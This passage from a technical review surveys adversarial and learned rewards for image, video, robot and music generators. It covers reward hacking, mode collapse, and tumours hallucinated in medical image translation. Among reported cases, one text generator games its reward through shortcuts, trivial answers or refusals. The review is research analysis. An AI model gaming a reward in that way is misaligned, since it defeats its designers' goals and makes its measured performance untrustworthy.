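The method can't detect a spurious feature that is the same in every demonstration. If everyone records their demonstrations in the same white room and the robot works in a grey one, wall colour always distinguishes the demonstrations from the robot's attempts.

The same paper uses a thought experiment to show how a reward might be exploited. Image classifiers that tell cows from camels often rely on the background, because cows tend to stand on grass and camels on sand. If a camera operator earned a reward for matching such pictures, and the background was the easiest thing to compare, the operator might film parts of the scene with no animal in them. The paper says that the link between spurious features and reward hacking still needs to be established.

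### Imitation from images and video since 2025

Much recent work changes what the discriminator receives. Ramazzina, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, remove appearance from video before training starts. They compare each frame with the previous one and keep only a sign for each pixel:

- +1 if the logarithm of its brightness rose by at least a threshold C;
- −1 if it fell by at least C;
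- 0 otherwise.

Using logarithms makes the difference between the frames insensitive to overall lighting, since doubling the brightness of both frames adds the same amount to both logarithms. The method also shifts one frame by a pixel so that the edges of stationary objects don't vanish.

They tested it on simulated movement tasks in which the demonstration videos looked different from the agent's surroundings. With all the visual differences present, their agent scored 898, near the expert's level, while the best earlier method for such mismatches scored 203. The scores were 858 and 441 when only the background differed, and 603 and 123 when only the floor differed. Three older methods did poorly on most of the mismatches. One was PatchAIL, which scores an image patch by patch. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey, describes patch rewards as a way to get more detailed feedback than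 a single number provides, but the extra detail evidently doesn't help much if it concerns the wrong features.

The agents could not change how their surroundings looked, so their low scores suggest that the rewards were uninformative. The remedy again depends on prior knowledge, in this case that movement matters and appearance doesn't. Ramazzina and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail when appearance is part of the task, as it would be for a robot told to pick the ripe fruit. The remedy probably wouldn't have fixed the problem of memorised layouts, because the edges of the extra blocks would still show where the blocks were.

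Han and colleagues give the discriminator only a compressed description of the camera images, produced by a separate network that learns by predicting what the robot will observe next. The reward plays no part in training that network. When they let the reward shape the description as well, in simulation, the descriptions of the demonstrations shrank to nearly a single point for part of training in four of five runs. The discriminator could no longer tell demonstrations from the robot's own data, which made the reward uninformative, as it also is when the discriminator separates the two too easily. The number of successes fell from 244 to 100 on average.

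With the original design, a real robot learned to push a block using video from one fixed camera, and its best success rate was 63%. Behavioural cloning reached 26%, even though it also received the demonstrator's actions. The demonstrations showed the same robot, so the experiment did not test whether the method can ignore the difference between a human hand and a gripper.

The late drop in performance in simulation was traced to the planner, which searches for good actions, though it could easily be mistaken for a discriminator failure. The learned reward agreed with the true return as well late in training as before, but the planner had become worse than the policy trained on its results. At the last checkpoint, the robot succeeded in 34% of trials with the planner and 63% without it.

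### Failures that are hard to diagnose

Two other studies from late 2026 show how difficult it can be to attribute a failure to a spurious feature. Both used adversarial rewards that were not computed from images. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *TAD*, trained a large vision-language-action model (a network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements) to imitate a more skilled one. The discriminator at first received the robot's state and actions. Within a few steps, it classified these inputs with an accuracy approaching 99.8%, but the robot's success rate was 25.4%, compared with 26.2% before training.

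A low learning rate may have caused some or all of the original failure, although it looks like a textbook case of an uninformative reward, with the actions letting the discriminator identify the student. Removing the actions, along with other changes, left success at 26.2%. Success rose to 68.8% only in a run with a much higher policy learning rate, and to 76.6% with longer training and more updates per batch. At the low rate, even a method with access to the skilled model's own probabilities reached only 28.1%.

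Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, trained an agent to play a table game in which each player moves a peg to hit a ball. Their discriminator responded to a sensible feature, the distance between the ball and the peg. Its score fell steadily when they moved the ball away from the peg and kept everything else fixed. But it fell only from 0.52 to 0.50, and the agent ended up hovering passively around the centre.

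The expert's speed commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, while the agent's were at its limit of 1.0 on 99.65% of steps. Sohm and colleagues warn that the discriminator may have separated the two by speed alone, and that the flat scores don't prove why the agent failed. If the discriminator did rely on speed, the agent could have looked more like the expert by slowing down, but it never did. This is therefore closer to a case of an uninformative reward than an exploited one.

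### Testing for exploitation directly

In *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025) ran one of the few experiments designed to detect an exploited reward. Their robot starts with a plan from behavioural cloning, predicts the results of many small corrections, and carries out the one that a discriminator rates as most like the expert's behaviour. On 12 simulated manipulation tasks with camera images, this method consistently did better than cloning from the same demonstrations. Cloning still did worse on the tasks where they gave it five to ten times as many demonstrations.

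If the discriminator had loopholes, a more thorough search should find them, and true success should fall. The robot considered 256 candidate corrections at a time during training. After training, Jain and colleagues raised this number up to eightfold and found no drop in success.

This is good evidence that the reward could withstand a moderately harder search. But the search only adjusts a plan that already resembles the expert's, and training had repeatedly updated the discriminator on the results of such searches. A policy that could move far from the demonstrations over thousands of updates would test the same reward much more severely.

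## Does retraining the discriminator stop exploitation or delay it?

In experiments from 2025 and 2026 with image and video generators, retraining the reward model usually delayed the decline in output quality but did not always prevent a collapse. These generators are a harder test than the robots trained with VICE, because a generator controls every pixel and can change anything the reward model responds to. The methods that best avoided these failures also used an anchor, an extra training term that keeps the generator close to real data or an earlier version of itself.

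### When the score rises and the images get worse

These generators start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by a written prompt. After the basic training, developers often train them further with reinforcement learning. The reward typically comes from a preference model, which was trained on human choices to predict which images people like and whose weights stay frozen during this stage.

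A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The generator makes a group of images for the same prompt, and each image i with reward r_i gets an advantage

A_i = (r_i − group average) / (group standard deviation).

Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. This is policy-gradient learning with the group average as the expected return.

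In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev in this way with two frozen preference models. With HPSv2, the score kept rising while image quality collapsed at around step 160, leaving severely oversaturated colours. With UnifiedReward, the score also rose while the images drifted more slowly toward an unnaturally dark style.

Images with visible flaws can still do well on other automatic scores. The generator trained on HPSv2 produced oversaturated images, yet it beat the original FLUX on three quality measures not used in its training. It scored lower on a test of how well images match their prompts (58.77 versus 61.30). Adding a second reward for similarity between image and prompt only partly fixed the problem. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that combining rewards helped only partly, and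 that very different reward models led to images with visible artefacts.

However, a frozen reward model is only part of the cause. Wang and colleagues point out that similar images get nearly identical scores, so dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns negligible differences into large advantages. To test this, they kept UnifiedReward frozen but replaced each image's score with its win rate, the share of other images in the group that it outscored. This greatly reduced the drift toward darkness.

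The division can't be the full explanation, because they normalised the win rates in the same way. Win rates also don't reflect how far one image outscores another. Suppose four images score 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.90, and the last exploits a flaw in the reward model. With raw scores, its advantage is 1.73 and the other three advantages are negative. With win rates, its advantage falls to 1.34 and the third image's rises from −0.45 to 0.45. Training still favours exploiting the flaw, but less strongly, and it no longer discourages every ordinary image.

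The best results came from a frozen network built to compare two images directly. It raised the prompt-matching score to 69.46, compared with 63.62 for UnifiedReward's raw scores. So a frozen network can be much harder to exploit than the worst examples suggest, and a fair test of retraining has to keep the rest of the method the same.

### Retraining when the generator outscores its references

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) noticed in *The Image as Its Own Reward* that existing preference models gave low scores to many high-quality images. Their method, Adv-GRPO, uses such images as references. During training, it compares the reward model's average score for the generator's images with its average score for the references. If the generator's average is higher, the method treats this as a sign of reward hacking and retrains the reward model, with references as positive examples and generated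 images as negative ones. This retraining turns a preference model that was first trained on human judgements into a discriminator.

Adv-GRPO trained Stable Diffusion 3 against PickScore, a widely used preference model, while retraining only the last two layers of PickScore's image network. For comparison, Flow-GRPO trained the same generator against a frozen PickScore. The two methods ended with almost the same PickScore, 22.78 for Adv-GRPO and 22.82 for Flow-GRPO, up from 21.70 before training.

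Twelve expert raters compared pairs of images for 100 prompts in each reward setting, with three raters per question. They preferred Adv-GRPO's image quality to Flow-GRPO's 70% of the time. Retraining the discriminator had therefore prevented some damage that did not show up in the PickScore results.

But it did not remove PickScore's bias. Raters preferred the aesthetics of Adv-GRPO's images to those of the original Stable Diffusion 3 in 72.6% of comparisons, but Mao and colleagues acknowledge that training on PickScore still tended to sacrifice image quality. They also report that the generated images outscored the references throughout training. If that refers to the retrained score, the condition for retraining was always met, and retraining never made the references score higher than the generated images.

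The comparison is also complicated because Adv-GRPO, unlike Flow-GRPO, could learn from images made by a considerably stronger model than the one being trained. Qwen-Image generated these reference images, eight for each prompt. On the prompt-matching test in *Pref-GRPO*, it scored 78.36, while a later model in the Stable Diffusion 3 family scored 62.89.

The highest win rate over Flow-GRPO in the reward-hacking tests, 85.3% for aesthetics, did not involve a trained discriminator at all. In that experiment the main reward came from a program that checks whether the image contains the requested text. Because this check follows fixed rules, Mao and colleagues could not retrain it. They used the reward

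λ × (text accuracy) + (1 − λ) × (similarity to a reference image),

where a frozen network, CLIP, measured the similarity. Both methods reached a text accuracy of 0.91, up from 0.58. The better-looking images must have come from the references, since nothing in the reward changed during training.

A third version drops the preference model and trains a discriminator on DINOv2, a vision network that learned general image features without human labels. DINOv2 stays frozen. A small added network, the head, learns to separate references from generated images using features of the whole image and of randomly chosen patches. The reward is

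0.7 × (score for the whole image) + 0.3 × (average score for the patches),

and the head gets ten updates for each update of the generator. Freezing the features limits the head to differences that DINOv2 represents, which should rule out some spurious features.

Raters preferred this version to the original Stable Diffusion 3 for aesthetics, quality and match to the prompt, with a 72.4% win rate for aesthetics. It also beat a generator trained with a fixed reward, DINO similarity to the references, winning 66.3% of comparisons on quality and 75.2% on aesthetics. Against a generator fine-tuned directly on the references, it won more than 70% of comparisons on both quality and aesthetics, so access to good examples can't explain the whole gain.

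These comparisons favour a learned discriminator, but they don't isolate the effect of retraining, because none of them included a head that was trained once and then frozen. They also don't show that the head learned what makes an image good. When Mao and colleagues used anime pictures as the references, the same method taught the generator to draw anime.

### Frozen and retrained judges with the same examples

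In *FAIL*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to a direct comparison. They trained FLUX to imitate 13,000 images from a stronger Google model, with one image per prompt. In one condition, they trained a reward model to prefer these images to FLUX's own, then froze it. In the other, they kept training a discriminator on FLUX's latest images.

They also compared using the discriminator's gradients directly, as in Goodfellow's original method, with using a policy gradient based only on its score, as in SPIRAL.

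| Judge and training method | Steps | Match to prompt | Predicted human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original FLUX) | 0 | 51.84 | 8.71 |
| Frozen, direct gradients | 50 | 59.76 | 10.18 |
| Frozen, direct gradients | 400 | 57.97 | 8.90 |
| Retrained, direct gradients | 400 | 62.17 | 10.82 |
| Retrained, direct gradients | 800 | 63.38 | 11.17 |
| Retrained, policy gradient | 400 | 64.75 | 11.41 |

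With the frozen judge, the reward rose throughout, but the images were better after 50 steps than after 400. With the retrained judge and direct gradients, the images were still improving at 800 steps. Training therefore stayed useful for at least twice as long with the retrained judge. However, the method also mixes expert images into the generator's updates and treats them as perfect outputs, which keeps the generator close to the examples and may explain some of the difference.

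The last row looks best, but that version collapsed when training continued, despite a penalty for moving away from the original generator. Ma and colleagues attribute the collapse to the limited information in a score. The generator can use a gradient to work out how to change an image, but from scores it can learn only which images did well, so it can quickly settle on a few high-scoring kinds. Painting programs and robots may have the same problem, since they usually have no gradient to use.

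### A retrained reward that also collapsed

The clearest evidence that retraining can merely delay exploitation comes from *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small video generator, Wan2.1, against a latent reward model. Latent reward models score a generator's compressed, still noisy intermediate data, which saves the computation needed to produce each finished video. Scoring these data also makes exploitation easier, because small continuous changes to them can raise the score without passing through the step that turns them into pictures.

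With a frozen reward and no anchor, the score neared its maximum within about 20 updates. The videos blurred by step 15, showed grid patterns by step 24 and had collapsed by step 100. Su and colleagues then added an anchor by continuing the generator's ordinary training on real videos alongside the reward. This slowed the decline. Over 1,000 steps the score rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while the share of test videos with clear movement fell from 68.06% to 27.78%. By step 500, the reward model scored generated videos well above real ones, at 0.753 and 0.554. (The paper gives two different sets of quality figures for a frozen run at step 500. Both show a decline, but in one it is mainly in movement and in the other mainly in picture quality.)

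At first, retraining the reward model on the generator's latest output worked better than freezing it, and movement in the videos increased. Then the generator began to make nearly static videos.

| Reward | Step | Videos with movement (%) | Picture quality | Consistency of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| Frozen | 1,000 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |
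| Retrained, without the additions below | 350 | 83.72 | 62.71 | 94.57 |
| Same run | 400 | 70.83 | 62.79 | 96.32 |
| Same run | 450 | 16.67 | 57.61 | 97.07 |
| Full CoRE method | 600 | 86.72 | 64.40 | 92.89 |

The last column shows why a single quality measure can mislead. A subject that never moves looks the same in every frame, so its consistency score rises as the video gets worse. A lower learning rate only delayed the problem, with movement falling from 89.67% at step 300 to 19.44% at step 750.

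### How CoRE changes the target

Su and colleagues trace much of this collapse to the generator's target score of 0.9. The retrained reward model could barely separate real from generated videos and gave both about 0.55, so the generator never reached the target and every update kept pushing it toward a higher score.

CoRE replaces this with a relative target. For each prompt, it compares the generated video with a real video that people preferred. If ℓ is the reward model's score before conversion to a value between 0 and 1, the loss is

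max(0, ℓ(real) − ℓ(generated)).

When the generated video scores as high as the real one, the loss is zero and the reward no longer changes the generator. This happened on 44% of the generator's updates. An agent that maximises an ordinary adversarial reward has no such limit, because a higher score always earns it more reward.

Matching the score doesn't guarantee matching the video, especially if the reward model is weak. CoRE therefore adds a kernel anchor,

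1 − exp(−‖z(generated) − z(real)‖² / 2σ²),

where z is the set of features from which the reward model computes its score and σ sets how quickly the penalty grows. The term is zero when the features match and approaches 1 as they move apart. Ordinary training on real videos continues as a further anchor.

The last change is to what the reward model learns. Su and colleagues argue that a discriminator trained only on real and generated videos learns "realness". It can succeed by detecting artefacts that nobody would notice, and then it rewards anything that looks real, including a dull or shaky video. They add real videos with faults such as too little movement. With softplus(u) = log(1 + e^u), the reward model minimises

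softplus(ℓ(generated) − ℓ(good real)) + 0.5 × softplus(ℓ(poor real) − ℓ(good real)).

The first term falls when good real videos score above generated ones. The second falls when good real videos score above poor real ones, so the discriminator can't reduce it just by telling real videos from generated ones. The second term also remains useful when generated videos become hard to distinguish from real ones. None of the reported comparisons removes only the poor videos, so their contribution is uncertain.

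Su and colleagues did test the other two changes, by continuing to train one partly trained generator with different targets. With the absolute target, 56.9% of videos had movement at the end. The relative target raised this to 69.4%, and adding the kernel anchor raised it to between 81.9% and 84.7%, depending on the anchor's strength. They retrained the reward model in every run, so the target and the anchor made the difference.

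It is less clear how much the full method improves the videos. At step 600 its average over six quality measures was 84.05, compared with 81.38 for the original generator. But the retrained run without the additions had briefly reached 83.60, and the paper's appendix lists two runs of the full method that average only about 81.0 and 81.4. Picture quality also fell by about as much as it did with the frozen reward. Some of the extra movement was copied, because the kernel anchor pulls each video toward the camera and object motion of the real video for the same prompt.

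CoRE has therefore mainly been shown to keep training stable for a limited period. At the same learning rate, the run without the additions still had movement in 77.78% of videos at step 400, and Su and colleagues recorded its collapse at step 750. They report no results for the full method after step 600, so a slower collapse remains possible.

### Repetitive chords in live music

Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) provide a test in music, where the exploit was different. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, they trained a model to accompany a melody with chords in real time, without knowing which notes came next. Frozen networks rewarded chords that fitted the melody. The policy learned to score well by repeating a few simple chords, which were harmonious but dull.

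Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that receives only the chords and learns to distinguish the policy's sequences from those in a collection of songs. They add its reward, the usual −log(1 − D), to the reward for harmony and to four hand-written penalties for invalid output, long silences, stopping early and playing the same chord more than four times in a row.

The discriminator gets few updates, to keep its reward from becoming uninformative. For the first 200 steps, it gets one update for every five policy updates. After that, it is updated only if its average reward over the last three policy updates exceeds 1.0, which corresponds to D of about 0.63, so it trains again only once the policy has begun to fool it. In a run of 1,000 policy updates, the discriminator was updated only 27 times after the first 200 steps.

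The table gives the results on recorded melodies. Harmony is the share of time that the melody note belongs to the current chord, and diversity is the estimated number of distinct chord patterns.

| Chords from | Harmony, familiar datasets | Diversity, familiar datasets | Harmony, new dataset | Diversity, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
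| Reinforcement learning, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| The original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony. The second and third rows differ only in the adversarial reward. The effect persisted across three random seeds and with a different reinforcement learning algorithm. Both versions included a weak penalty for departing from an earlier model, so the penalty alone did not prevent the repetition.

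Twelve experienced musicians then played with three of the systems and gave the new one the highest average ratings for harmony, speed of adaptation and their own sense of control. Its lead over an earlier reinforcement learning system was statistically significant for speed and control. This part of the study doesn't isolate the discriminator's effect, because the earlier system had also trained on less data and lacked a term that encourages varied choices.

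A further experiment shows that the discriminator depended on the hand-written rules. When Wu and colleagues removed all four penalties, reward hacking returned and the policy produced sequences that were not valid chords. These should be easy for a discriminator to recognise, since the songs contain nothing like them. The discriminator probably didn't help because −log(1 − D) never falls below zero, so a policy whose output is recognised as fake loses only the adversarial part of its reward and can still receive the part for harmony. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output brought back valid chords.

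*Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) describes a similar problem with text. Its generator earned rewards for writing false answers that were hard for a detector to catch. The generator soon found shortcuts, so the researchers added two checks to confirm that each answer was false. It then learned to give trivial or meaningless answers or to refuse, so they had to add another penalty.

When Wu and colleagues gave the discriminator the melody as well as the chords, diversity fell from 26.6 to 23.5. They suspect that the discriminator had memorised particular pairs of melody and chords, much as Żołna's robot discriminator memorised the positions of blocks.

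### When a discriminator trained once is enough

Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) show in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* that a discriminator can work very well without retraining, given the right penalty for moving the generator away from its starting point. They train a discriminator to separate real images from those of a pretrained generator, freeze it, and use VICE's formula, log D − log(1 − D), as the reward. The parameter β sets the strength of the penalty.

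As in the drawer experiments, the best policy under such a penalty multiplies the starting probability of each image by exp(r/β). With the best discriminator, r is log(p_data/p_start), where p_start is the starting generator's distribution. If β is 1, the result is

p_start × (p_data/p_start) = p_data.

The generator ends up with exactly the distribution of the real data, and the reward never has to change.

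The frozen reward reproduces the data's proportions only when the anchor has the right strength, as the two-image example from the first section shows. The agent starts with proportions of 0.2 for type A and 0.8 for type B, while the data contain 0.8 and 0.2. The rewards are log 4 for A and log 0.25 for B. As before, an agent without an anchor would make only A. With β = 1, the new proportions are 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, which match the data. With β = 0.5, the agent overshoots and makes A about 98% of the time.

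The discriminator also has to be accurate. To limit the influence of irrelevant artefacts, Beltran-Velez and colleagues gave it only the features of a frozen, pretrained vision network. With these features, even a linear discriminator was enough. On the image generator SiT, the method reduced the distance from real images, by a standard measure, from 9.38 to 2.62. It also raised scores from human-preference models that weren't used in training. However, the method can't correct faults that the pretrained features don't represent.

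An anchor to the starting model keeps training close to a model that is usually worse than the one its designers want. When Mao and colleagues added such an anchor to Flow-GRPO, PickScore reached only 21.84 and the images looked worse. They found that a strong anchor penalty blocked learning and a weak one allowed reward hacking. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026), GARDO penalises only the images for which the reward is most uncertain, and gradually updates the anchor model.

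The same survey describes DDRL, which keeps the generator close to real data instead of to an older model. Its penalty is the divergence KL(p_data ‖ π), where π is the generator's distribution. The penalty grows large when the generator stops producing something common in the data, so it directly discourages mode collapse. DDRL's developers tested it with more than a million GPU hours and 10,000 human evaluations.

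Of the three ingredients, the anchor has the strongest evidence for preventing collapse. CoRE's runs became stable only with a better target and a stronger anchor, and Beltran-Velez and colleagues needed no retraining. FAIL and the music study provide good evidence for retraining, but mainly that it extends useful training and restores variety. The reference data defined the standard in all of these methods and sometimes improved the images without a trained discriminator. However, FAIL's frozen judge shows that good references don't protect a reward from exploitation. It is still unknown whether CoRE needs retraining, because Su and colleagues did not test their relative target and kernel anchor with a frozen reward.

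## What a perfect match of images would still leave unspecified

A defender of adversarial rewards could blame the failures described so far on incomplete training. In Goodfellow's proof, the ideal outcome is an exact match between the generated images and the real ones. If an agent achieved this match, the discriminator could not tell its images from the real ones, so training would have eliminated any trick that made them differ.

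A perfect match between the agent's images and the data would not determine how the agent made its images, whether each one was right for its input, or whether the data expressed what the designer wanted. A real discriminator may also accept much less than a perfect match.

### What a finite discriminator misses

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, replaced the unlimited discriminator of Goodfellow's proof with discriminators that have a fixed number p of adjustable parameters. They measured the difference between two distributions of images, μ and ν, by how far the best such discriminator can separate their average scores:

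d(μ, ν) = max over D of |(average of D over μ) − (average of D over ν)|.

Now draw m real images at random and build a generator that produces only those images, each equally often. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and

m ≥ c × p × log(Lp/ε) / ε²,

then, with probability at least 1 − e^(−p), no discriminator with p parameters can separate the generator's output from the full target distribution by more than ε. Here L limits how quickly scores can change when the parameters change, and c is a constant. Apart from the constant and the logarithm, p/ε² distinct images are enough.

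The proof has four steps:

1. Fix one discriminator. By a standard bound on random sampling, the chance that its average score on the m images differs from its average over all real images by more than ε/4 is at most 2 exp(−ε²m/2).
2. Discriminators with nearly equal parameters give nearly equal scores. A finite grid of parameter settings can therefore stand in for all of them, and the logarithm of the grid's size is at most proportional to p log(Lp/ε).
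3. Add up the chances of failure over the whole grid. If m satisfies the condition above, the total is tiny.
4. Moving from any discriminator to the nearest one on the grid changes each average by at most ε/8. The two averages therefore differ by at most ε/2 for every discriminator at once.

Since the result covers every discriminator of that size, retraining can't produce one that does better. But if the real images vary continuously, this generator's Jensen–Shannon divergence from them, the measure used in Goodfellow's proof, is log 2, the largest possible value.

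The objective therefore permits mode collapse, because the generator gains almost nothing from variety beyond about m images. The theorem doesn't explain the most severe cases, however. For a discriminator with a million parameters and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million images. A discriminator of ordinary size could detect the repetition when an agent paints small variations on a single face, so the cause of the collapse probably lies in the training or in the agent's tools.

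Arora and Zhang looked for the milder form in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017). Their test relies on the birthday paradox. If a generator produces N images equally often, a sample of about √N will probably contain a duplicate. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) lists such estimates for two generator designs trained on 200,000 small pictures of faces. The estimates were about 160,000 distinct faces for DCGAN, an early design, and about a million for ALI. A sample of 400 faces from DCGAN would therefore probably contain a duplicate. A generator with great variety can also produce duplicates if it strongly favours a few images, though that would be a fault too.

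Arora and colleagues point out that more real images won't close this gap. Paired examples don't apply when an agent generates freely, because no single output is correct. A larger discriminator helps, since the number of images sufficient to fool it in this construction grows with p. Bai, Ma and Risteski argue in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) that discriminators designed for a particular family of generators can in principle reduce mode collapse.

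Making the discriminator larger may not be enough to ensure that the generator matches the target distribution. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that some fairly simple generators can be far from the target distribution and still fool every discriminator of feasible size whose scores change at a limited rate as its input changes. The proof assumes the existence of certain pseudorandom generators, functions that stretch a short random input into a long output that no efficient test can tell from true randomness. It shows that such image generators exist, but not that training would find one.

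### Many ways to make the same picture

Even if the two distributions match exactly, an image discriminator receives only the finished picture. Several sequences of commands, a, may render the same picture x. The share of the agent's output that consists of x is then

p_agent(x) = sum of π(a) over all sequences a that render x,

where π(a) is the probability that the policy produces sequence a. Matching the data fixes this sum but not how it divides among the sequences.

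Even for a simple drawing of ten separate, uniform lines, an agent can produce the same image in about 3.7 billion ways (10! × 2¹⁰), because it can make the lines in any order and draw each in either direction.

Leaving the process unspecified is harmless if only the picture matters, and it lets an agent find an efficient method nobody had thought of. It causes problems when the designer also cares about the process, as with the unnatural pen strokes in the Omniglot experiments. In robotics the process usually matters, and a photograph of a mug on a coaster doesn't show whether the arm hit something on the way.

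More finished images or a larger discriminator can't help the discriminator distinguish two methods that produce the same image, because its input is identical in both cases. Examples that pair each picture with a recording of how someone made it can help, because the discriminator can then compare actions as well as results, as Ho and Ermon's did. But the designer then needs those recordings, while SPIRAL needed only finished images.

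### Right as a set, wrong one by one

A system that has to turn each input into a particular output can match the target set and still get individual outputs wrong. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Let g be the correct translation, and let m be a rearrangement of the inputs that leaves their distribution unchanged. Applying m and then g produces the same distribution of outputs as applying g alone.

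If the inputs follow a bell curve with mean μ, the reflection m(x) = 2μ − x is one such rearrangement. With a mean of 50, an input of 30 gets the output meant for 70. Cycle consistency doesn't rule this out, because the reflection is reversible and a second network can rebuild every input perfectly without a hidden signal like CycleGAN's.

Shrestha and colleagues tested existing methods on a task that requires only turning pictures of handwritten digits by 90 degrees. Several methods produced good rotated digits but the wrong ones, so a 7 could come out as another number. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) reports the same kind of mismatch in flow matching, a way of training generators without a discriminator. The problem therefore comes from matching distributions, whichever method is used.

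Paired examples can solve it surprisingly cheaply. Shrestha and colleagues prove that a single correct pair is enough to identify the translation if three main conditions hold:

- One reversible translation turns the whole source distribution into the target distribution.
- The system matches that distribution exactly.
- Each input feature affects only some of the output features, in a pattern that separates it from the others, and the system looks for the translation with the fewest such effects.

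In a two-dimensional test, adding one pair to the method cut the average error from 0.83 to 0.17. On the digits, its error with one pair was 0.20, compared with 0.60 for CycleGAN. Real photographs fit the conditions less well, so the researchers used ten pairs for turning outlines into rotated shoes. The measured perceptual difference was 0.32, compared with 0.65 for CycleGAN and 0.29 for a method that needed a shoe-type label for every image.

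### Tumours that appear and disappear

The theorem requires the target set to have the same content as the source set. If their content differs, an exact match forces errors. For example, if 50 of 100 source scans show a tumour but only 10% of the target scans do, an exact match leaves 10 translated scans with a tumour, so at least 40 must have changed from tumour to healthy. If all 10 tumours appear in patients who had none, 60 scans have changed, because 50 lost a tumour and 10 gained one.

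| Target scans with a tumour | Translated scans with a tumour | Fewest scans changed | Most scans changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| 50% | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Balancing the target set removes the forced errors, but as the third row shows, a perfect match is still possible with every scan wrong.

An ideal discriminator rewards the forced errors. If a system translated every scan correctly, tumours would appear in 50% of its output but only 10% of the target set. Under the reward from the first section, log(1 + p_data/p_agent), a scan with a tumour would then receive 0.18 and a healthy one 1.03.

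Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, demonstrated the effect on brain scans. They used 1,700 image slices from a synthetic dataset, half of them with tumours, and trained networks to convert one type of MRI scan (FLAIR) into another (T1). They set aside 300 slices for testing and built training sets from the rest, with tumours in 0% to 100% of the target images in steps of ten points. For each of these 11 proportions they trained three kinds of system:

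- CycleGAN, with unpaired images and a source set that always had tumours in half its slices;
- a conditional GAN, whose discriminator receives each source image together with its real or generated translation;
- a network trained only to reduce the pixel error on matched pairs, with no discriminator.

A separate classifier, with 80% accuracy on test images, then labelled each translated slice as showing a tumour or not. With CycleGAN, the share of slices labelled as having tumours rose with the proportion of tumour images in the target set. CycleGAN removed tumours from patients' scans when its target set contained only healthy images, and added tumours to healthy scans when the set contained only tumour images. The labels for the conditional GAN's output varied less with the mix, but its pixel error still varied. In some examples from both GANs, the tumour changed size but the classifier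 still labelled the slice correctly.

The network without a discriminator was the most consistent. It failed mainly when it was trained on slices without tumours and then used to translate a slice with one. When it was trained only on slices with tumours, it could still translate healthy slices, probably because a slice with a tumour also contains healthy tissue.

The experiment shows the direction of the effect more reliably than its size, because the classifier often made mistakes and the most extreme training sets are unrealistic. It also doesn't isolate the benefit of pairing, because only CycleGAN had different proportions in its source and target sets. Paired images necessarily have matching proportions.

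The problem also occurs outside medicine. *Semantically Robust Unpaired Image Translation for Data with Unmatched Semantics Statistics* (2020) calls it semantics flipping and notes that common quality scores encourage it, because they also measure how closely the output matches the target set. According to *Bridging Day and Night* (2026), systems that turn daytime street scenes into night ones tend to insert headlights and traffic signals, which make a picture look more like the night images.

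More unpaired data with the same proportions would not solve this, and a larger discriminator would enforce the wrong proportions more strictly. Class labels help only partly. *Breast cancer classification in point-of-care ultrasound imaging* trained a separate CycleGAN for each diagnosis so that features of one would not appear in images of another. This made such artifacts less frequent but did not eliminate them.

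### Medical image translation in 2026

Cohen and colleagues advised doctors not to interpret translated images directly. Recent results are more encouraging when training uses paired scans. In *Can AI Detect What Is Not Injected?*, Heidarikahkesh, Schreiter and colleagues (2026) trained a conditional GAN to predict what a breast MRI would look like after an injection of contrast agent, which makes tumours stand out. They trained it on 1,870 examinations that included scans from before and after the injection.

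They then ran a tumour detector, trained by other researchers on real contrast scans, on 250 new examinations. Any overlap with a lesion counted as a detection. The detector found 91% of the 69 malignant lesions on the real contrast images and 84% on the generated ones, including two that it had missed on the real images. With so few cases, the size of the difference is uncertain. The study did not vary the share of tumours in the training data, so it can't show whether pairing protects against the bias that Cohen and colleagues found.

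Paired examples also can't supply information that the input lacks. In *Simulating dynamic tumor contrast enhancement in breast MRI*, a conditional GAN failed to reproduce an area inside one tumour that appeared to be dead tissue and was not clearly visible before the contrast injection. It also brightened some areas that should have stayed dark. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) advises against using generative models for tasks where the training data can't determine a unique answer, such as producing a CT scan from a PET scan.

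When paired images are unavailable, researchers now add explicit controls. *PRISM* (Yoshai and Shaked, 2026) matches distributions without a discriminator and trains a gate that sets how much each part of an image may change. The gate tends to preserve features typical of the target set and let others change. This suits differences in staining, but the gate could also let a tumour change if tumours like it are rare in the target set. For medical images, *PRISM* therefore adds a safeguard that uses diagnoses to keep the content consistent.

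Other researchers check the output afterwards. *Multipath cycleGAN for harmonization of paired and unpaired low‐dose lung computed tomography* outlines blood vessels, muscle and fat before and after translation and compares the results. A check like this can catch changes only in the structures the researchers chose to measure.

### The dataset as a specification

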